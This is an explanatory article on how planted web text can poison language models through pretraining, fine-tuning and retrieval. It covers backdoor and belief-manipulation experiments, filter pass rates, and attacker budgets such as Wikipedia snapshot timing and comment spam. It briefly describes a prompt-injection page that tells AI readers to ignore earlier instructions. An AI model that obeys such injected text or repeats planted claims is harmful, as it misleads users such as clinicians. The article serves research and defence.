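# Memetic sabotage of AI knowledge systems: how planted information can corrupt specialised models, and how they can be protected

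## What is memetic sabotage, and how does public information reach a specialised model?

Memetic sabotage is the deliberate spreading of claims or ideas so that an AI system absorbs and repeats them. For example, someone might publish hundreds of web pages falsely stating that two drugs are safe to take together, in the hope that a medical chatbot will one day repeat the claim to a doctor. The saboteur can do this without breaking into any system, as long as the people who build and run the AI later collect the published text.

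"Memetic sabotage" is a rare phrase with no clear origin, and it is not a technical term in computer security or machine learning. "Memetic" comes from "meme", a word the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced in 1976 for an idea or habit that spreads from person to person by imitation. Military writers later used "memetic warfare" to mean the fight over public opinion on social media. Memetic sabotage differs in that a machine has to pick up the idea first, and people encounter it only when they ask the machine a question.

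### How a language model gets its knowledge

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost everything an LLM can state about the world comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. After each small batch, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the standard example of a trained model assigning a high probability to "mat" after "The cat sat on the".

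Models learn facts in the same way. If many pages state that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" becomes the probable way to finish that sentence. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false one that appears often enough, with little to contradict it, can become probable too. The weights can hold surprisingly fine detail. Understanding AI's writer gave 143 words of a colleague's new article to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model named the colleague as the author, although the article was newer than the model.

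A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it does little except continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. When the purpose is to turn the base model into a helpful and safe assistant, they usually call this post-training. Like pretraining, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and developers can also use it to specialise a model in a field such as law or cardiology.

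Text can also reach a model while it is answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software turns the user's question into a search, takes the best-matching passages from a document collection or the web, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model uses that input to write its answer. This process doesn't change the model's weights, and a later question starts a new search.

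A falsehood in a model's weights can surface in any conversation that touches its subject, and it stays until somebody retrains the model, whereas a falsehood in a retrieved document surfaces only when the search returns that document. As DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out, an operator can block a web domain that feeds falsehoods into search results, but can't do the same for falsehoods the model absorbed during training.

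### Four ways to build a specialised model

"Specialised model" is a loose term for any AI system built or adapted for one field. It covers at least four designs, and the false drug claim from the opening example would have to enter each by a different path.

A developer can train a model from scratch using only texts from its field, which for medicine would be journal articles, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The saboteur's web pages then can't enter the training data directly. The claim would first have to enter the literature, perhaps in a fraudulent paper or in a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) in an archive that the developer copies whole. If it does, it goes into the model's weights, and fewer texts may contradict it than on the open web, since a narrow collection might hold only a handful of texts on any one pair of drugs. Training only on field texts is also hard to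 keep up, because there may be too few of them to teach a model ordinary language. If the developer adds general web pages to make up the shortfall, the saboteur's pages could be among them.

Most specialised models start instead from a base model pretrained by somebody else, which the specialist fine-tunes on field data. The resulting model inherits whatever the base model took from the web, and the specialist often cannot inspect it. The fine-tuning data are usually better guarded. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that companies often check and curate their private post-training data by hand, whereas pretraining sets are to some degree unverifiable because they are so large. A small medical team that downloads a question set is in a weaker position than those companies. The public repository Hugging Face alone hosts over 100,000 datasets,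 according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*.

Clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove what a model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues planted four kinds of behaviour during pretraining, and three of them still had a measurable effect after post-training. However, their post-training taught the models to be general assistants and did not train them on field texts that contradicted the planted claims. The result therefore suggests that planted claims could survive medical fine-tuning, but it does not measure whether they do.

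The third design joins a base model to a curated document store. A hospital might let the software search only the guidelines, drug labels and review articles that its staff have chosen. The saboteur's pages can be retrieved only if a curator, or an automatic feed that the curator trusts, adds them to the store. A bad document affects only the answers for which the search retrieves it, and deleting it stops the damage. But the model that writes the answers was still pretrained on the web. If the store has nothing on a question, the model may answer from its weights, and a user may not notice.

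People also use general assistants with live search as specialists, whether or not they were designed for that. For these assistants, the open web is the document store, so a planted page can reach an answer as soon as the search system has indexed it, without waiting for a new model. Carl Miller, who studies information warfare, treats this as the central problem. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) writes that poisoning the retrieved sources works on the live web "without touching the model at all". The false claim lasts for only one answer at a time, but it can become more durable if the assistant's maker later collects the same page to train the next model, or collects other pages where users have pasted the assistant's answer.

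Real products mix these designs. A company can fine-tune a base model on medical text, give it a curated library, and let it search the web when the library doesn't yield an answer. Planted information can then reach the product through any of these parts.

### What planted text can be meant to do

Security researchers sort attacks on a model's training data by the attacker's goal. Data poisoning is the general term for adding text to that data to change how the model behaves.

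One aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors, designed to make a model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with a harmful request. Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones on the researchers' measure, so routine testing could easily miss the backdoor. The widely quoted finding that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a model concerns a gibberish backdoor, and does not show that 250 documents can plant a belief.

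Belief manipulation needs no trigger. It makes a model favour a claim or a party in ordinary use, for every user who asks. To test it, Zhang and colleagues drew up 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and wrote 50 questions about each pair. They used 40 of these to make the planted dialogues, in which an assistant always took the chosen side, and kept ten back for the test. For the facts, the chosen side was always the wrong one. Their criterion of success compares two probabilities. Suppose that HP is the favoured brand of printer and Epson its rival. Let *a* be an answer that ranks HP first on some point, such as thrift with ink, and *b* the same answer with the two names exchanged. The attack succeeds if the model gives *a* the higher probability:

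p(*a*) > p(*b*).

To meet this standard, the planted answer only has to be more likely than the correct one, so a user might still see the correct answer much of the time. Even so, after post-training, one of their larger models answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both states to support the claim.

Memetic sabotage is mostly belief manipulation, or its counterpart in retrieval, where the planted document supplies the claim and the model's weights do not change. It is not sharply distinct from a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues describe a backdoor's trigger as a function *T* that alters an input *x*, for instance by inserting an odd string of letters. They also allow *T(x) = x*, where the attacker leaves the input unchanged and the planted behaviour appears on a whole class of inputs, such as all those that discuss political issues. A false belief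 about one drug roughly fits this description. The drug's name acts as the trigger, and patients and doctors type it in without the attacker's involvement.

Some attackers would settle for general degradation, making a model worse at everything. *Mess AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes producing as much bad data as possible so that advanced AI becomes unreliable or impossible to build. This seems a poor way to corrupt a medical system in use, because ordinary testing is best at catching a broad decline, whereas a model can pass its tests and still give a wrong answer about one drug interaction.

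Memetic sabotage is deliberate, but models also pick up errors that nobody planted, from outdated guidelines, jokes and honest mistakes. Some writers call that poisoning too. The essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* raises the concern that blog posts predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals may make such goals more likely once the posts are in the training data. The people who wrote those posts were not attacking anything. Text affects a model in training the same way whether or not it was written to cause harm, so checking claims against good evidence helps in both cases, while looking for coordinated publishers helps only against saboteurs.

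Prompt injection plants instructions, whereas retrieval poisoning plants a false statement. An injected page might contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend a certain clinic. Designers can try to stop a model from following instructions it finds in documents, but they can hardly stop it from using the information in them, because that is the purpose of retrieval.

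### Where the two main ideas come from

Data poisoning predates chatbots. Zhang and colleagues trace it to 2012 work by Battista Biggio and others on machine-learning models far simpler than today's. Fendley and colleagues date its first use against deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images so that an image classifier would misread signs with the sticker. Researchers later applied the method to text, using short strings such as "cf" in place of the sticker. They carried over the terminology too, but still don't use it consistently. Some use "poisoning" only for tampering with data that the victim then trains on, while others include giving the victim a finished model whose training the attacker controlled.

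The term "LLM grooming" comes from the study of propaganda. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that tracks disinformation, introduced it on 26 February 2025 in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, a report on the Pravda network of automated pro-Russian websites. The group used the term to mean mass-publishing and copying a narrative across many sites so that the programs that gather text for language models would collect it. It inferred this purpose from the network's size and how badly the sites served human readers, and considered it the most likely of several possible purposes. It also distinguished grooming from data poisoning, describing grooming as more covert. That distinction is hard to maintain, because publishing a narrative to change a model's weights, and succeeding, is data poisoning as security researchers define it, with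 belief manipulation as the aim.

Other writers soon broadened the term. Eight days after the report, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, described the same network as infiltrating the data that chatbots *retrieve*. Ridl, a journal on Russian affairs, applies "grooming" both to pretraining and to what models take in after release, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) uses "AI grooming" and "data poisoning" as synonyms. When a chatbot repeats a propaganda site's claim, the word "grooming" therefore doesn't make clear whether the claim is in the model's weights or came from a search, and so whether blocking the site would fix the problem. Asking the model the same question with search switched off is a reasonable first test.

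### The usual threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. In memetic sabotage, the usual attacker is an outsider who can publish on the web but cannot see or change the training pipeline. Such an attacker can do more than run a website. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists editing online encyclopedias, posting on social media and news platforms, and search-engine optimisation, which means getting pages noticed by the programs that crawl the web.

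Zhang and colleagues model an attack on training data in which the attacker may add documents with any content, up to a budget *ε*, the planted share of all the training text. An *ε* of 0.1 per cent is one billion tokens in every trillion. The attacker does not know the model's design, cannot choose when in training the planted documents appear, and has no influence over post-training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers stronger attackers, including foreign powers with advanced hacking skills and employees inside an AI company, who could reach data that no member of the public can. Monitoring the public web would do little against attacks of that kind.

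The route also affects how soon an outsider can tell whether planted pages were used. If the target is a live-search assistant, the saboteur can ask it a question the next day, see whether the pages came up, and rewrite them if they did not. A saboteur who targets a model's weights may wait months for a new model, and cannot find out in the meantime whether any page was used. Zhang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by putting the planted documents into the training set themselves. On the open web, a saboteur depends on a crawler finding the pages and the developer's filters letting them through.

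## Can planted text get into training data?

Planted text can get into training data, although most of it is dropped before training. Suppose the saboteur with the false drug claim posts it as a comment under a health article. Before a model can learn from the comment, a crawler has to fetch the page, an extraction program has to keep the comment, and the document containing it has to pass a series of filters. Researchers have estimated the odds of text getting through each step. Others have searched public archives for known propaganda and tested whether a finished model can reproduce it.

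### From web page to training text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive that publishes a new crawl of roughly two billion web pages each month. Its crawler finds many pages through sitemaps, which are files that list a website's pages. Site owners can use another file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to stay away, though a crawler can ignore the request. Common Crawl saves each page's HTML, the code that the server sends, but does not run the scripts that many sites use to load their content afterwards.

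Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe the next steps in the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open training set that takes 97 per cent of its documents from Common Crawl. An extraction program strips out menus and other boilerplate, leaving plain text. Rule-based filters then drop documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are the wrong length, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols. A language filter drops text that doesn't look like English. Finally, a small model called a quality classifier scores each document, and the developers keep those above a threshold for their topic. Developers usually train such classifiers on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. No stage checks facts, and a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia passed when Graf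 and colleagues tried it.

Developers also remove duplicates, which should weaken a campaign that copies one article across hundreds of sites. How much this helps depends on where they look for copies. The developers of FineWeb, another open training set drawn from Common Crawl, removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter the training set repeatedly. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, of which only 58 million were distinct.

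Some developers also have a language model rewrite web documents in cleaner prose. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned documents paragraph by paragraph. The random characters of a gibberish backdoor, the kind of odd string that many laboratory attacks rely on, survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents, but plain claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent.

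### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get data into it, and found two weaknesses in how people distributed large datasets at the time.

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images from those addresses. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M or 0.10 per cent of COYO-700M.

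To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found no sign of such an attack. The attack only affects people who download from the live addresses. Common Crawl stores its own copy of each page, so a new domain owner can't change the copies already stored.

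The second weakness concerned Wikipedia, which publishes complete snapshots of itself, twice a month for the English edition, and doesn't let crawlers copy the live site. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The program went through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined this with 18 months of records on how fast editors reverted bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest figure 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits to test these estimates, and a real attacker would probably manage less, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing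 and bans vandals.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Six image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that lets a downloader discard any file that has changed. In one older set of 3.3 million images, though, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and a strict check would discard all but the 1.1 million that matched the original exactly. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested shuffling the order of articles or holding back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. By their figures, waiting one day would let editors catch about 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent after five minutes.

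### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. Nearly all the rest comes from ordinary websites that an outsider does not own, and many of these let strangers write on them. Graf and colleagues devised an analysis they call HALFLIFE to estimate how often a comment on such a site would end up in a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

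P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

"Injectable" means that an outsider can put text on the page, and "captured" means that the text is still there after crawling and extraction. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. Without posting anything on real sites, they replaced the existing comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the altered pages through the Dolma 3 tools.

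| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The document passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| It passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| It passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5 per cent, of the documents that reach them. Including the rates for the first two stages, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent, of the pages an attacker tries would put a planted document into the training set. To plant 250 documents, the number from the gibberish-backdoor experiment, an attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, pages. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments. Software that posts comments automatically could do this with modest effort.

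Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes an attacker who has tried to plant text on every page in Common Crawl, so it gives an upper limit, not a forecast of what a real campaign would achieve.

Whether a comment passes the filters seems to depend mostly on the page around it. The filters score whole documents, so a short comment under a well-written article is kept or removed along with the article. Documents with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, close to the 5.5 per cent for documents with planted comments. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate.

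The first stage of the estimate is probably too high, because a page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, allowed posting without an account. If that proportion held throughout, the chance of inclusion would drop to 0.03 per cent and the attacker would need about 820,000 pages. Spam filters and human moderators, which the simulation left out, would raise that number further. The later stages could be too high or too low, because they describe a single open pipeline. Large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which nobody outside has measured.

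Anyone can pay to put words on thousands of pages through advertisements, but those words don't reach the training text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. About 93 per cent were empty placeholders, and none held a text advertisement. Advertising networks choose and load an advertisement only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl never does. The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most slots filled, but three-quarters of the advertising units were now frames whose contents browser security rules hide from the surrounding page. Some 5.6 per cent did contain readable text, but it was all either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page themselves.

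### Propaganda in the archive

JavaScript has also kept one influence campaign's articles out of the archive, apparently by accident. In early 2026, DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies online influence operations, searched Common Crawl for text from known campaigns. One was Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had archived many Glassbridge sites, but their articles load through JavaScript, and DFRLab found no article text when it opened several of the saved pages.

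The Pravda network of pro-Russian sites offers crawlers a sitemap. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this concentration will almost certainly skew what future models say about Russian foreign policy. The count can't establish that, because it covers raw pages before any developer has filtered them, and those pages are a tiny fraction of even one monthly crawl.

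Forty thousand pages is also little compared with what Russia publishes openly. In FineWeb, after filtering and deduplication, Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, collected between 2013 and 2025. State media from all countries, a category that includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, came to 0.19 per cent of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, down from 0.36 per cent in 2013. Within that small share, however, the part from outlets under government editorial control grew from 39 to 93 per cent. (With ratings of the outlets from 2022 instead of 2025, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.)

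The last jump, after mid-2024, happened mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. The number of their pages in the archive fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Similarly, if reputable medical journals and health services blocked crawlers while sellers of miracle cures allowed them, the archive's medical content would become less reliable even if no one planted new pages.

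Overall percentages can also hide how much slanted text a model sees on one subject. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24 per cent. In some languages even the overall share is large. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur pages in the multilingual set. Likewise, the effect of the false drug claim depends on its share of the few pages that discuss those two drugs, which could be high even if its share of the web is negligible.

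The presence of this material shows that ordinary curation lets slanted text through if the text is fluent and looks like news. It is not evidence of sabotage, because governments wrote much of the material for human readers, some of it years before chatbots became popular. An informal count in Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* is weak further evidence that curation lets such text through. He searched Nemotron, a curated training set from the chip maker Nvidia, for documents from "Pravda" domains and found 30 per million in its high-quality part and two per million in its low-quality part. His wider count of such domains in Common Crawl starts in 2013, so it probably includes long-established newspapers of the same name, and he judged only 2.68 per cent of those documents to be hardcore propaganda.

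### Can a model recite the planted text?

Anyone can search an open training set, but the makers of many leading models keep theirs private, so researchers have to look for traces of the training data in the models themselves. In a text-completion test, they give a model the opening of a known document and check whether it continues with the same words. The test works best on a base model, because fine-tuning for conversation obscures what the underlying model would have written.

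DFRLab ran the test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. It chose a January 2023 article from Russia Today (RT), a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. When given the article's opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It did nearly as well with a Chinese state broadcaster's press release, which Glassbridge sites had carried in a form crawlers can read.

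The model failed when tested on text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from the campaign's "Reliable Russian News" site during 2023. Most of the Pravda network's output could not be tested, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles after that.

Long matches carry weight because of how a model produces text. The probability of a whole passage *y* after a prompt *p* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

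P(*y* | *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *p*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

If a model that had never seen a passage had a one-in-two chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, and fifty in a row less than once in a quadrillion. Short matches are therefore weaker evidence that a model has memorised a passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave an open model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens. It correctly completed 7.54 per cent of the passages in its training data, but also 1.84 per cent of similar passages that were not, so about a quarter of the apparent recitations were no better than guesses.

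For this reason, Cooper and colleagues argue that a completion test needs a control, meaning comparable text that the model cannot have seen. DFRLab reported no control. Its RT result is still hard to explain as guesswork because the match is so long. In another of DFRLab's examples, the model completed the documentary title "The Legacy of War", which would be weak evidence by itself because the title is so ordinary.

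Waight and colleagues tested commercial models on distinctive phrases from Chinese state media and, for comparison, on phrases from general web text. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the web text. However, the web text came from CulturaX, so the models may well have trained on it too. The result suggests that the models had absorbed state media about as well as the rest of the web, but it doesn't show how many completions were correct by chance. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete such phrases at substantially higher rates.

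Even a convincing match doesn't show which page the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, collected the passages they could reproduce word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained the models again. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had stayed in the data, and some passages, such as simple counting patterns, were easy to predict anyway. When the researchers also removed close matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Llama could therefore have learned the RT article from RT's own site, from a site that copied it, or from long quotations by its critics, and blocking one domain might have made no difference.

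We can learn even less from a failed test, because models memorise only part of what they train on, and often too weakly for it to show in their output. In tests on books with another Llama model, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model would produce it only once in 10²⁷ attempts. The filters show that archiving does not guarantee ingestion. DFRLab draws the same conclusion from the Doppelgänger failure, but the failure doesn't prove it. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without being able to recite them. The model could also have learned a claim from them that it now states in other words, which a test of exact wording would miss.

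A page's presence in a crawl is thus weak evidence that any particular model trained on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, 7.2 per cent of the documents with ordinary comments passed the filters. At that rate, about 2,900 of Pravda's 40,000 pages would reach a training set, or two to three times as many if all of the pages passed as English. A page missing from Common Crawl may still reach a model, because a company's own crawler may run scripts or visit other sites. The best evidence comes from searching the filtered training set, as Li and colleagues did with FineWeb. A hospital or company that builds on a model with open training data can search that data for the claims that matter most in its field, but with a closed model it has to rely on the developer's word and on completion tests.

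## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Planted text that gets through the filters is a small fraction of a model's training data, and how much a saboteur needs depends on the aim. In one set of experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a secret trigger appeared. In another, a similar volume of text praising one brand over its rival shifted a model's preference by about 11 percentage points, and ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the shift.

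Researchers used to describe the amount of poison mainly as a share of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published what they called the first test of whether poisoning in pretraining outlasts post-training. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens and usually planted 0.1 per cent of them, or 100 million tokens. They argued that this share was realistic because Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the data for the open model they were copying, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Such an attacker would control nearly 0.3 per cent of that model's training data.

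They tried smaller shares only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens. They tested belief manipulation only at 0.1 per cent, where the 100 pairs of products and facts shared 100 million tokens, or about a million per pair. The study therefore didn't test whether a belief can take hold with less.

Large models are hard to poison if success depends on the share of training text that is planted, since 0.1 per cent of ten trillion tokens is ten billion. If it depends on the number of planted documents instead, an attack that works on a small model needs no more of them to work on a large one. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine which matters, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

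### A backdoor from 250 documents

To separate the two, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. For each of these eight set-ups, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

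A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger followed, and then several hundred tokens picked at random. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each finished model 300 openings it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

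A text's perplexity would be 50 if the model gave every token a probability of one in 50. Gibberish has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The backdoor also tended to appear at about the same point in training at every model size, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

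Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so a model can train on another hundred billion tokens without seeing an example that teaches it to respond to the trigger differently.

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, so the researchers also tried to make a model switch from English to German. They took a published copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, saved partway through its training, and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in. In each poisoned document they inserted three Latin-sounding words and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

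Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed can differ from 250, depending partly on how they are spread across training batches. When the researchers put more poisoned documents in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the number of separate weight updates matters, but they did not confirm this. In another test, they fed fully poisoned batches to copies of Pythia from early, midway and late in training. Each copy learned to switch languages after four batches, or roughly 4,100 documents.

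Fine-tuning takes far fewer planted examples than pretraining. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

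An attacker would first have to get those examples into someone's fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing a web page. The effect may also spread to other subjects. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data could change a model's recommendations and its grasp of concepts on subjects missing from that data, with success rates above 70 per cent.

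### Tilting a preference between two brands

A saboteur spreading a false drug claim wants the model to write fluent but false text without needing a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested something closer to this by planting text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The planted answers gave varied reasons for the preference, such as safety, comfort or cost.

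They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 52 billion tokens for the largest. Each poisoned model's training data contained text about only one pair of brands. They used Zhang and colleagues' comparison of probabilities to score how often each model preferred the planted brand. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent, and the clean models scored between 51 and 57 per cent.

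The shifts below are percentage-point differences from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of brands. "Tuned" means after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of helpful and safe conversation. These examples contained no planted text. The planted token counts are calculated from 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Base model, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.1% |
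|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150M | 60,000 | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709M | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the share of comparisons in which the 1.3-billion-parameter base model preferred the planted brand rose from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent. A hundred times as much poison raised it only to 71.5 per cent. After instruction tuning, a shift of two or three points remained at either rate, which could be chance with 20 test questions for each pair of brands.

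Larger base models seem more vulnerable at 0.001 per cent, but the same percentage also gives them more planted text. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.1 per cent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01 per cent were both trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much other text. Not every such comparison is as close, and Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to make it. Still, it suggests that for preferences too, the amount of planted text matters more than its share, at least before fine-tuning.

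Tuning reversed the effect of size. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The reason is unclear, since all the models were tuned the same way.

These figures come from planted text laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried plain "Q" and "A" labels, and text with no labels, which looks more like an ordinary web comment. At 0.1 per cent, all three formats shifted the largest base model (1.3 billion parameters) by 18 to 19 points. After tuning, shifts of 2.6 and 2.2 points remained from the two labelled formats, and none (−0.3) from the unlabelled text. However, the researchers tested every tuned model in chat format, so a preference learned from plain text might have survived in other kinds of output.

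### Can 250 documents change any answer?

The 250-document result does not mean that a few hundred web pages could change what a model says on any subject, though people sometimes cite it that way. The brand experiments provide a rough check. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens at the lowest rate. These similar volumes produced a complete backdoor in Souly's experiment and a tilt of 11 points in Graf's, or about two after tuning.

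The 11-point figure is the one to compare with the gibberish backdoor results, because those models had not been through tuning either. The comparison is still rough, because the models differed in size and in how much clean text they were trained on per parameter, and a rise in perplexity can't be converted into a change of preference. Graf and colleagues also repeated the same 40 short texts many times, whereas each gibberish document was different. A more varied set of texts might have had a larger effect.

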